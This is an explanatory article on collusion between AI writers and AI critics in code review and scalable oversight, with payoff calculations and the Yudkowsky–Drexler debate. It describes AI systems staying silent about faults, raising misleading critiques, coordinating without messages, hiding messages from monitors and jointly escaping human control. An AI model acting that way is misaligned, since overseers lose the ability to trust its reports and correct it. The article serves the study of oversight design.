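# Collusion among AI systems and the problem of judging AI-generated critiques

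## What it means for AI systems to collude, and why overseers rely on AI critics

Companies that build and use artificial intelligence increasingly check AI work with other AI systems. One system writes a program, a research result or a plan, another looks for faults in it, and a person reads the list of faults and decides what to do. This protects people only if the second system reports the real faults and the person can recognise them. The two systems may instead cooperate when the people in charge need one to check the other independently, which researchers call collusion. Or the checking system may make plausible but false complaints, by mistake or on purpose, and the person may have no way to tell them from true ones. Below, "overseer" means the person or organisation responsible for checking an AI system and able to correct or stop it.

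### Why people no longer check the work alone

The change is clearest in software, where companies measure it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025.

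Human review has not kept pace with the amount of code being produced. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each change people made to Meta's software roughly doubled in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves, account for more than 80% of that rise. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agents' change requests drew no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. Someone may still have read the code in those requests, but the lack of comments gives little sign that they read it closely.

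Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

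People may be unable to check AI systems' work because it is too difficult or because there is too much of it. Early writers on the problem mostly considered difficulty, imagining a future system whose work no expert could follow. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume will overwhelm people long before that, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who admits, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." A person who lacks time could still check any single piece of work properly, but a person who lacks the expertise could not check even one and needs a different kind of help.

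Researchers call the general response scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people supervise AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2016 definition about making effective use of limited human oversight, and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. OpenAI's Maja Trębacz applies the idea to code in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, saying that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

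The case for using AI critics is that confirming a bug somebody has already located is easier than finding it, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. An AI system can therefore do the searching and leave a person to check what it found. When they tested this on summaries of short texts, people who could see an AI system's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The gain was similar for flaws that a human writer had planted on purpose.

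Two years later, OpenAI researchers McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved the test to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then had AI reviewers and other contractors look for them. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience in the programming language and spent around fifty minutes per review, but the AI reviewers caught substantially more of the hidden bugs. The researchers also ran an AI reviewer over ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first human rater had passed as flawless. When the AI reported a problem, a person read its criticism and checked the answer again, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Second raters working without the AI's criticism marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. Part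 of that gap must come from real faults that people had missed, but false criticisms that persuaded the person checking would also raise the 24% figure.

Some would rather keep people informed than give them AI assistants. Bodkin and colleagues propose something like an oral examination, in which engineers explain their AI-written work to independent examiners without AI help, and development stops if they cannot explain it. This would test the engineers' understanding without showing them what is wrong with the code.

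### A program, a critic and a judge

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives an example that can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A language model writes an entire code base, which people cannot reliably evaluate because it may contain many subtle bugs. Suppose the program stores a company's customer records and has a hundred thousand lines. The company has a second AI system review it, and an engineer must decide whether to deploy it.

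The reviewing system is the critic, and each specific claim it makes that the program has a fault is a critique. In one example from the experiments of McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only in one permitted folder, but the function tested only whether a file's address began with the folder's name. The critic quoted the line and explained that another folder with a similar name would pass the test. This is a good critique because an engineer can confirm it in a minute or so.

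The engineer is the judge, who decides which critiques to accept. If a second critic replies that the folder test is harmless because another part of the program blocks such files, the engineer has to decide which claim is right, which is called adjudication. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before the judge, and each earns its reward by winning. An audit usually comes later. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes it from routine monitoring as a deeper examination of records after the event. If customer records leak, auditors go back through the logs of the writing system and the critic to establish what each of them did.

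Something close to this arrangement is already common. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in an article with the same title as the talk, say that an AI critic reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI, and that by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Anthropic also runs an automated reviewer on all its proposed changes, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. For changes it rates as low-risk, Meta uses a system that combines a risk score, an AI reviewer and automatic tests. By the time Adams and colleagues wrote, this system had put 331,000 changes into use, some of them with no human review. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the system picks out safe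 changes to begin with, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on dangerous ones.

Sources differ on whether these practices count as scalable oversight. Trębacz presents OpenAI's code review as scalable oversight in practice, while Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The two statements are compatible if "protocol" means a formal procedure such as debate. The companies describe a simpler process in which an AI critic reviews a code change and a person usually reads the critique.

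### Collusion, and what only looks like it

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Oversight is concerned with a slightly narrower category, cooperation that overseers do not want and that defeats a check they rely on. A writer and a critic that work together to fix a bug are also cooperating, but the engineer wants them to. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of separating useful from harmful cooperation the boundary problem. It rules out simply forbidding AI systems to cooperate.

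Suppose the program contains a fault that would let an outsider read the customer records, but the critic reports no faults. This could happen for quite different reasons.

The two systems may have agreed on it by exchanging messages. Human cartels often work this way, through secret meetings or written agreements, and they leave evidence that an investigator may be able to find.

They may also have cooperated tacitly, with no message passing between them. Firms in a market can do this by matching each other's prices, because each has learned that undercutting brings retaliation. Pricing algorithms can do the same. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. In the simulations in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of language-model pricing agents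 that were alike and gave weight to future profits kept prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents mostly weakened the effect, though a difference in model size could strengthen it, because the smaller agent followed the larger one's lead. A critic would be doing something similar if it let the fault through because it expected the writer to be lenient with the critic's own code next week, and there would be no message to show that they had agreed.

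The remaining possibility is that the critic overlooks the fault for the same reason the writer did, without any cooperation. This may happen when the two are copies, meaning separately running instances of the same trained model. Hammond and colleagues note in a footnote that two systems' decisions can match because of a common cause, and not only because the systems communicated. Tacit cooperation depends on what the critic expects of the writer, whereas a critic that is merely similar to the writer would pass the same faulty line even if it believed the line came from an unrelated source. The distinction is somewhat less clear with copies, because their similarity might lead them to cooperate tacitly if each expects the other to reason as it does.

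OpenAI's code reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as the code writer, shows how hard it is to interpret possible signs of collusion. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on wholly AI-written changes, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written ones. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found more of the bugs in human-written code. Either shared blind spots or harder-to-spot bugs in AI-written code would produce this pattern. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on AI-written code and that oversight has not meaningfully weakened, but they concede that they have no clean, direct measure of whether the model is learning to get around its own checks.

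Collusion needs separate attention from shared mistakes, even though both can let the same fault through. One reason is that many promising approaches to AI safety, including scalable oversight, rely on AI systems not cooperating with one another, as Hammond and colleagues observe. Another is that the two problems have different remedies. A second critic built by another company may well catch a fault that two copies of the same model both miss, but it adds nothing if it colludes with them.

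### Silence and false alarms

A critic can fail the engineer by not reporting a real fault. Often it hasn't found the fault, but it may also have information that its report doesn't include. Saunders and colleagues trained each of their models both to judge whether an answer was flawed and to explain the flaw, then compared the two abilities. They found no clear evidence that the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them closed as models grew, and inferred that even large models have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques. This result doesn't imply a motive to withhold information, since the models may have lacked the skill to explain what they could detect.

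The opposite failure is a false alarm. The critic might tell the engineer that the program will corrupt records when two customers log in at once, and the engineer spends a day looking for a bug that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that AI critics invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than human reviewers did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, so a company that instructs a given critic to miss less will normally get more false alarms from it. A person working with the critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone.

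Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted some extra silence, on the grounds that engineers ignore a noisy reviewer. They express the aim as a sum that each critique should make as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real fault would take ten hours to repair later, checking a critique takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes one hour more. The critique is then worth showing if it has more than an 18% chance of being right. For a fault that would take only two hours to repair, the chance has to exceed 67%. This calculation assumes that an hour of checking settles whether the fault is real. It doesn't help if the engineer still can't tell after an hour, or even a week.

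A critic that colludes with the writer can, most obviously, stay silent about a real fault, but it can also raise false critiques that take up the attention the real fault needed. False critiques can also arise without collusion. A critic can make an honest mistake, and one that is rewarded for convincing the judge may allege whatever the judge will find convincing. An overseer could therefore rule out collusion entirely and still have critiques that nobody can sort into true and false.

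Researchers disagree on four questions, and the engineer faces each of them in some form. If the critic discovers that the writer left the fault on purpose, will it work with the writer or report the misconduct to the overseers? Incidents at AI companies in 2026 have made this a practical question. Can the overseers recognise collusion, given that two innocent copies may hand in the same clean report? Can a judge who knows less than the critic tell a true critique from a false one? And can a judge who does this for a single critique still do it for a large volume of them, at a company like Meta, where the automated system alone handles more than 25,000 changes a day?

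## The view that capable AI systems will cooperate against their overseers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who was among the first to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, expects a sufficiently capable critic to side with the writer. In 2022 he replied to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could get reliable answers from several untrusted AI systems by having them check one another. Yudkowsky imagined twenty systems, all much smarter than people, that would each do better if all twenty cooperated than if they all betrayed one another. People have set up incentives meant to make them betray one another anyway. Yudkowsky thinks it takes some hubris to expect this to work, because the systems don't want the outcome that people want and are much better at finding alternatives. A simple method may be enough, in which each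 system estimates how likely the others are to cooperate and cooperates if the estimate is high enough.

Drexler replied that researchers were dismissing promising approaches because of loose talk about smart entities, and that dismissing them required something like a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to produce one, since some possible set of twenty superintelligences surely includes a traitor. He also accepted that fairly weak AI systems might fail to cooperate. He claims that strong systems would naturally cooperate, and he doubts that weak ones could do anything useful enough to protect people from stronger systems built six months later. His view is therefore compatible with AI critics working well today, which makes it hard to test.

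Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they imagine a city of sociopaths that a few children nominally govern. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which suits the children, who use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. The children probably lose power once the sociopaths can take the chest. The supplement also describes the dilemma of choosing a critic that is clever enough to understand every trick of the system it watches but not clever enough to betray its overseers.

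### Why different goals don't keep AI systems apart

Two AI systems can have different goals without being in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. People who want to play AI systems off against each other often point out that the systems would have no loyalty to one another. If training has left the writer and the critic with goals that their developers didn't intend, those goals probably do differ, but that doesn't make the contest between them zero-sum.

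Suppose each system values controlling the future at 1 and every other outcome, including its rival's victory, at 0. If people shut both down, each gets 0. If the two escape human control and flip a coin to decide which one controls the future, each can expect 0.5, so both prefer the coin flip. In a zero-sum contest, each would value its rival's victory at −1, so the coin flip would be worth 0 and neither would have reason to prefer it to a shutdown. Another participant in the 2022 discussion drew this comparison, and Yudkowsky endorsed it.

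Overseers might try to build AI systems whose goals really are opposite. Yudkowsky allows that this could give at least one of them an incentive to betray the other, but thinks it would require far more control over an AI system's goals than current training methods provide. Another participant in the discussion thought it would be easy, because anyone can change "make as many paperclips as possible" to "make as few as possible". That works for a written goal, but developers don't write down a language model's goals. They reward it for certain behaviour, and a critic rewarded for beating the writer in training doesn't necessarily have the goal of making the writer lose.

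Yudkowsky gives an example similar to that of the writer and the critic. A system that secretly wants only staples designs a machine, and a system that secretly wants only paperclips inspects it. Even without knowing what the inspector wants, the designer could commit to sharing whatever it gains with any inspector that approves the design. The inspector would need to verify this commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks systems of merely human ability could not do.

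### When it pays to stay silent

A simple game shows how much the writer and the critic would need to trust each other. Suppose the fault in the engineer's program would let them seize something worth 1, which they would split equally. If both stay silent, the plan succeeds with probability 0.6, so each expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If either reports the fault, the plan fails. A system that reports is certain to receive 0.05, while one that stays silent when the other reports gets nothing.

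| The critic's payoff | Writer stays silent | Writer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critic stays silent | 0.3 | 0 |
| Critic reports | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the critic believes the writer will stay silent with probability q, the expected value of silence is q × 0.3. Silence is the better choice when q × 0.3 > 0.05, which means q is above about 0.17. The critic could therefore think the writer is 80% likely to report and still do better by staying silent.

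Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Cooperation brings the largest reward but is risky, while the safe choice guarantees a smaller one. The game has two stable outcomes: both systems stay silent, or both report. Which one they reach depends on what each system expects the other to do. Overseers could remove the temptation to stay silent by offering a reward of more than 0.3 for a report, but Yudkowsky and Soares think people can offer very little compared with what the systems could take.

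They also think the temptation would peak just before people solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what their developers intend. They compare solving it to completing a ritual that would make the children rulers forever. Until alignment is nearly solved, a misaligned system (one whose goals its developers didn't intend) can wait for a better opportunity. Suppose that reporting keeps open a later opportunity worth 0.15. Reporting is then worth 0.2 in total, and silence is the better choice only if q is above 0.67. Once the later opportunity disappears, the threshold falls back to 0.17. This complicates plans to have AI systems do alignment research while other AI systems check it, because a long record of honest reports would come from a time when the incentives were different.

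Yudkowsky's version has twenty systems, so each system's share of the prize is worth only 0.03 after allowing for failure. That is less than the reward of 0.05, so every system would report. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that people can offer far less than that. With a reward of 0.001, a system does better by staying silent if it thinks each of the other nineteen is at least 84% likely to stay silent. Drexler includes large numbers of systems among the conditions that disrupt collusion, and these figures give him some support. But the 84% figure assumes that the nineteen decisions are independent, and people who share Yudkowsky's view don't think they would be.

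### Cooperation without messages

Overseers could make betrayal more tempting by offering a larger reward for exclusive information. Suppose they give 0.4 to a system that reports alone, but still only 0.05 each if both report. The critic now does better by reporting whatever the writer does. It gets 0.4 instead of 0.3 if the writer stays silent, and 0.05 instead of nothing if the writer reports. Yet if both report, they get 0.05 each, when they could have had 0.3 each by staying silent. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and under standard game theory both systems should report.

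The recommendation is less obvious if the writer will probably make the same choice as the critic. Suppose their choices match with probability p. The critic's expected payoff is 0.3 × p if it stays silent and 0.05 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) if it reports, so silence is better when p is above about 0.62. This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence of the other player's. Under causal decision theory, the match is irrelevant because the critic's choice doesn't cause the writer's, so the critic should still report. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly as a curiosity, but Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that AI systems may use the same module to make their decisions.

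The clearest case is a writer and a critic that are instances of the same model. When they face the same choice, they run nearly the same computation, so the critic can use its own conclusion to predict the writer's. Kundu and colleagues prove that exact copies that reason this way will settle on the best outcome available to players who all act alike. They add that exact copies are rare, because the two would need the same instructions and surrounding software as well as the same model. A writer and a critic have different instructions. But in the version of the prisoner's dilemma that they analyse, full cooperation is the only stable outcome if each player thinks the other is more than 50% likely to follow its change of plan. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the system it watches,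 partly because when one instance of a model goes wrong, others are likely to do the same.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues that even different AI models might think alike enough to cooperate against people. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as people in every area.) Bad reasoners go wrong in many different ways, but there is only one truth to find, so AI systems should reason more alike as they improve. Each could then predict the others by examining its own thinking. Ruthenis compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without having discussed it. A third criminal, whom they know less well, tells a different story and looks like a liar. The two had no wish to harm the third, and AI systems could likewise leave people out of their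 arrangement without malice.

The argument is weakest where it infers that systems that reason alike will make matching choices. Two excellent chess players reason in much the same way, which helps them predict each other, but neither plays for the other's benefit. Prediction leads to cooperation only if each system also makes its choice depend on what it predicts the other will do.

Such conditional cooperation can need very little information. In earlier work, each player could read the other's whole program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) shows that a single number can be enough, if it is a credible measure of how different the players' decision rules are. In the paper's example, mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player a payoff of 3. Each player sets a threshold and cooperates only if the difference it observes, which includes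 some random noise, is below that threshold. If both set the threshold at 1, they always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to betray more often, the two players become less similar. That player then cooperates 80% of the time and the other 90%, and the first player's payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. This shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that it will arise by itself. In the paper's experiments, randomly initialised policies trained against each other generally learned to betray, and they cooperated partially only after special preliminary training.

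Kundu and colleagues had nine current language models play a prisoner's dilemma once, after reading a score for their similarity to the other player. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, betrayed the other player almost every time. With the score, six of the nine went from always betraying at 0% similarity to always cooperating by 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini betrayed at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but stopped at higher scores. The models' written reasoning suggests that those that cooperated mostly thought it served their own interests. Kundu and colleagues also cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more, a trend that would support Yudkowsky's view if it continued.

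However, the models were not predicting each other very carefully. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses. This is only limited reassurance for an overseer, because cooperation between two critics is still a problem when their reason for it is bad.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told instances of thirteen models only that the other players ran the same model, and gave them no way to communicate. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint result in five of seven types of two-player game. Even some small models came fairly close to the best joint result in stag hunts, which have the same structure as the first reporting game. Several small models did very badly when the two players had to choose different actions, which suggests that copies would find joint silence easier than a plan with separate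 roles. The small models also did much worse in teams, where the researchers didn't test the two strongest models because of the cost. Neither experiment included an overseer whom cooperation would harm, so the results are better evidence about whether models can cooperate without messages than about whether a critic would choose to.

### Ruthenis's common-sense case

Ruthenis finds the argument from mutual prediction plausible but unnecessary. Powerful groups that hate each other often exploit weaker ones together, as oligarchs and colonial powers have done. Ruthenis thinks this happens because the powerful can talk to one another much more easily.

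The essay illustrates this with a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to exploit the rivalry between two industrial nations by offering to help one trap the other. The offer is worth considering, but the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. At those meetings, the favoured nation uses the offer to bargain with its rival, which works out what is going on and makes a better offer. The tribe loses because it isn't present when the terms change. Overseers who occasionally offer a critic a reward could be in the same position if the critic and the writer exchange messages all day.

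If the alliance depends on easy communication, overseers can weaken it by restricting what the systems say to each other. Ruthenis doubts they could do this reliably, because very capable systems might hide messages in ordinary output. One commenter disputed the historical analogy, objecting that colonial powers mostly fought each other, that tribes took sides, and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, probably in part because of the allies they chose. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off for playing both sides. The commenter had claimed only that outcomes varied, which is enough to show that the strong don't automatically ally with each other, but not that the weak usually benefit when they don't.

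### Why not ally with people?

In the 2022 discussion, one participant argued that misaligned AI systems have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with people, as long as people still have some power. Yudkowsky answered that the systems could form an alliance without shared values because each could model how the others think, and that people can't model the systems well enough to join. If people could, he added, they could negotiate with one system and wouldn't need several to watch each other.

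*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the supplement, makes a similar point. AI systems might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a new system that they trust to represent them, while people couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Betraying people also wouldn't ruin an AI system's reputation with other AI systems, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs.

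This reply is strongest for systems far beyond human ability. A critic that finds a fault in the engineer's program only needs to believe that the company will give it the reward; the engineer doesn't have to understand its mind. People can also make explicit offers, and a single system that accepted one could expose all the others. But people would struggle to credibly promise a share of future resources close to what a successful plan would bring. A reply to *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that the overseers have an advantage because a critic can report the writer openly, and even tell the writer so, whereas collusion is a secret agreement.

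Another objection is that the systems would eventually turn on each other. A fight after people have lost control wouldn't help them, but the prospect of one could change what the systems do beforehand. If the two systems will fight over the prize instead of splitting it, and the critic thinks it has only a 10% chance of winning, silence is worth at most 0.06 to it, compared with a certain 0.05 for reporting. Silence is then the better choice only if q is above 0.83, so the weaker system is more likely to report the other. Ruthenis replies that the systems could avoid the fight by building a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of their own. To do that, they would have to solve the alignment problem for themselves, which superintelligences might manage but present systems show little sign of doing.

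The most hopeful objection questions whether all the systems would be sociopaths. Developers may partly succeed at alignment, and their failures may differ between systems. If one system wants to preserve people but take away their pleasures, and another wants to preserve people and increase their pleasures, they can compromise by preserving people and leaving their pleasures alone. Partly aligned systems would then have a natural point of agreement, while misaligned ones would share only a temporary interest. The commenter who argued this compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Another participant replied that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much to win the war in Europe. Ruthenis conceded that the essay hadn't answered the strongest argument of this kind. Another reply, in the 2022 discussion, was that the AI systems might still kill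 everyone at once and divide up the universe, and that the only difference might be that a little of what they then built was more to human taste. The commenter answered that some plausible designs would not kill people, but didn't expect people to stay in charge either. That would still be a failure for an overseer who wants to remain able to correct AI systems.

One of Ruthenis's commenters, taking a software engineer's perspective, thought the whole scenario unrealistic. The commenter argued that companies could run even a superintelligent system as a service that answers one request at a time and forgets each one, with no time to consider alliances and no way of knowing whether anyone is watching. But companies don't always run AI systems this way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes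 OpenAI agents that used a shared message board to coordinate an attack over several days.

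## The view that collusion can be prevented by design

Drexler (2019) thinks that companies, which decide how their AI systems run, can choose arrangements in which collusion fails. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he considers systems that answer questions far better than any person could and that may be willing to deceive whoever is asking. He would have several systems propose answers and others criticise the proposals, without trying to make any one system trustworthy. The conditions would be set so that each system should expect to do worse by joining a deception. If this works, people can use very capable systems for AI safety research before anyone knows how to align them.

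According to Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the idea dates from about 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it. The essay presents the argument as part of what Drexler calls an agency architecture, modelled on how organisations run large projects. Competing AI systems propose plans, and people choose a plan with advice from other competing systems. Specialised agents then each do a limited part of the work, while separate systems monitor them and report to people. For the customer-records program, the company would have several systems write rival versions and several others look for faults, and the engineer would still decide which version to deploy.

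Drexler also answers Yudkowsky's doubt that weaker systems could do anything useful before stronger ones arrive. In 2022 he suggested using the weaker systems to design, test and build defences early, so that whatever stronger systems later planned would have little effect.

### Six pairs of conditions

The 2019 report lists five conditions that help collusion and five opposite ones that disrupt it. Drexler added a sixth pair, on communication, in 2022. The examples below apply all twelve conditions to the engineer's program.

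| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few: one critic checks the program | Many: twenty critics check it |
| Effect of one report | Small: the program passes if most critics approve it | Decisive: one confirmed report stops the program |
| Similarity | The critics are copies of the writer | Different companies trained the critics, some of them specifically to beat this writer |
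| Communication | The writer and the critics can message each other freely | Each critic receives the code and can send only a report to the engineer |
| Repetition and visibility | The same systems meet every day and see one another's past reports | Each critic decides once and never sees what the others did |
| Shared knowledge | Every system knows who is checking and that conditions favour collusion | A critic doesn't know whether others are checking, or whether the fault is a test |

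Experiments on price-fixing support some of these conditions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two language-model agents that could see each other's past prices settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. When one agent lost access to its rival's prices, the markup fell to 7%. This result supports Drexler's condition about visibility, because an agent that can't see what its partner does has trouble rewarding loyalty or punishing betrayal.

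The number of agents had a less consistent effect. Three agents colluded more successfully than two, with prices 36% above the competitive level. Prices were 11% above that level with four agents and 3% above it with five, where they never settled within 1,000 rounds. Drexler's wording has changed in a way that fits these results. In 2019 he wrote that the potential for collusion decreases as the number of systems grows, while the later versions say only that larger numbers *can* make collusion harder.

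Some kinds of diversity reduced collusion more than others. Prices were only 10% above the competitive level when only one of the two agents took future profits into account. They were 2% to 8% above it when a language model faced an older kind of algorithm that learns by trial and error and didn't respond to the model's attempts to cooperate. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one from the same family left the figure almost unchanged, at 21%. A company that bought a smaller version of the writer to act as its critic would therefore get very little of the diversity Drexler has in mind.

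Another result should worry Drexler's supporters somewhat. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, which they describe as more capable than the open model they had mainly used. Two forward-looking agents raised prices by 57%, and unequal access to data reduced this to 42%. That removed about a quarter of the markup, compared with about two thirds for the open model. The comparison covers only two models, with five runs per condition for GPT-5-mini, but the change is in the direction Yudkowsky would expect.

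Drexler also argues that developers have ordinary reasons to create the conditions that disrupt collusion. Several competing proposals give better answers than one, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a fixed model that starts each problem afresh gives more stable results. These are good reasons, but companies also want to save money and to have agents that remember earlier work. OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, runs on the same underlying model as the code writer.

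### One working arrangement is enough

Drexler takes his opponents to hold that superintelligent systems will find a way to collude however people arrange them. To refute this, he needs only one arrangement in which collusion fails. Critics can't rebut that example by describing a similar arrangement that wouldn't work, just as one collapsed bridge doesn't show that bridges are impossible. Drexler quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who said that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions" and that nobody had yet set them out.

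This is a sound reply to the claim that collusion is inevitable, and Yudkowsky concedes that some possible group of superintelligences would include a traitor. But an overseer has to choose a particular arrangement and needs to know that every strategy open to the systems inside it will fail, including strategies no person has thought of, so Drexler also has a sweeping claim to defend. A commenter on his 2022 post similarly objected that people deciding which research to pursue need to know how likely an approach is to work, not just that it could work somewhere. Drexler agreed that likelihood matters, but answered that his approach complements efforts to align individual systems and needn't compete with them.

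Drexler considers the worst case, in which superintelligent systems infer a great deal from very little information, including one another's existence. He argues that they would also infer that some of the others have different knowledge and opposing roles, and would see that collusion is risky or infeasible. This follows only if the conditions meant to disrupt collusion really hold, since systems that perceptive would also notice if they didn't.

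Yudkowsky also objects that systems able to catch each other's deceptions have to be good at thinking about deception and other minds. He would prefer a single system that thinks only about one engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all, though he doesn't expect that to go well either.

### Twenty critics instead of two

In the reporting game, twenty systems that split an expected prize of 0.6 get only 0.03 each, so a certain reward of 0.05 is enough to make them all report. Suppose the overseers can pay only 0.01. Silence now pays off for a system only if all nineteen others stay silent too. If each does so independently with probability q, silence is the better choice when

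q¹⁹ × 0.03 > 0.01

which means q is above about 0.94. With two systems and the same reward, q would only have to exceed about 0.03. A conspiracy of twenty therefore needs its members to be almost sure of one another, while a conspiracy of two can get by on very little trust.

These figures hold only if a single report is enough to stop the plan. Twenty independent critics that each report with probability 0.1 will produce at least one report 88% of the time, because the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the company waits for three reports before it acts, the chance of stopping the plan falls to 32%. But acting on the first report makes the company more likely to respond to a false alarm, since any of the twenty critics could raise one.

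One commenter argued in 2022 that larger numbers can help conspirators. Authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. But this example doesn't meet Drexler's second condition, that collusion fails unless everyone joins, because a coup can succeed with only part of the circle.

### If the critics are copies

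If one critic reports 10% of the time, twenty critics that always act alike will also produce at least one report only 10% of the time. They average two reports, as twenty independent critics would, but they either all report or all stay silent. Four independent models with five copies of each would do somewhat better, producing at least one report 34% of the time.

Similarity also reduces the trust that collusion requires. With a reward of 0.01, a critic that expects the other nineteen to act as a block has reason to stay silent if it thinks they are at least 33% likely to do the same. If they decide independently, it must think each of them at least 94% likely to stay silent. Copies that all want the same future may also not care which of them brings it about, so each could value the whole prize of 0.6 instead of only a share. A copy that expects the others to stay silent would then give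 up 0.6 to gain 0.01 by speaking up.

A commenter on the 2022 post objected that copies of an AI system may treat one another's choices as tied to their own, and that nobody knows how to build systems that reliably avoid this. The commenter also doubted that companies could restrict communication between models working over the internet, and noted that language models share much of their knowledge because they learn from much of the same text.

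Drexler first answered that some of his conditions might fail in these cases, but that this doesn't prove all arrangements fail. He then agreed that copies need careful handling. Overseers should often count several copies as one source of information, however many reports they produce. But copies can't coordinate on new information if they have no way to share it, and overseers can restart a copy from a saved state and test how it behaves under different circumstances. Many of the roles he has in mind, such as designer and tester, call for different systems anyway.

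This is a good answer for an overseer who can choose among different systems. But on this view, twenty copies of one model don't provide the protection of twenty different critics, and there may be few independent models. In a 2023 discussion of Drexler's report, one participant argued that AI development had moved away from his picture, towards a few companies each running many copies of one large model. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) maintains that AI has developed as he expected, because systems with many components have become dominant. Both claims can be true, because a system's many components may all run on the same model.

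Another participant in the 2023 discussion reported that a fresh session of GPT-4 could recognise rule-breaking text that a user had tricked another session into writing. Different instructions were apparently enough to make one copy a useful check on the other. But neither copy had anything to gain from protecting the other, so this is better evidence about shared mistakes than about collusion.

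A comment on the open agency architecture, a related safety proposal, takes a middle position. The commenter finds Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of systems, but sides with Yudkowsky about unconstrained two-player contests such as debate, where the commenter expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the players become superintelligent. The reporting game gives some support to this division. Two debaters need little trust in each other, and if they are copies that see each other's every move, several of Drexler's conditions favour collusion. Rewarding each debater for the other's loss helps prevent collusion only if the debaters care about winning.

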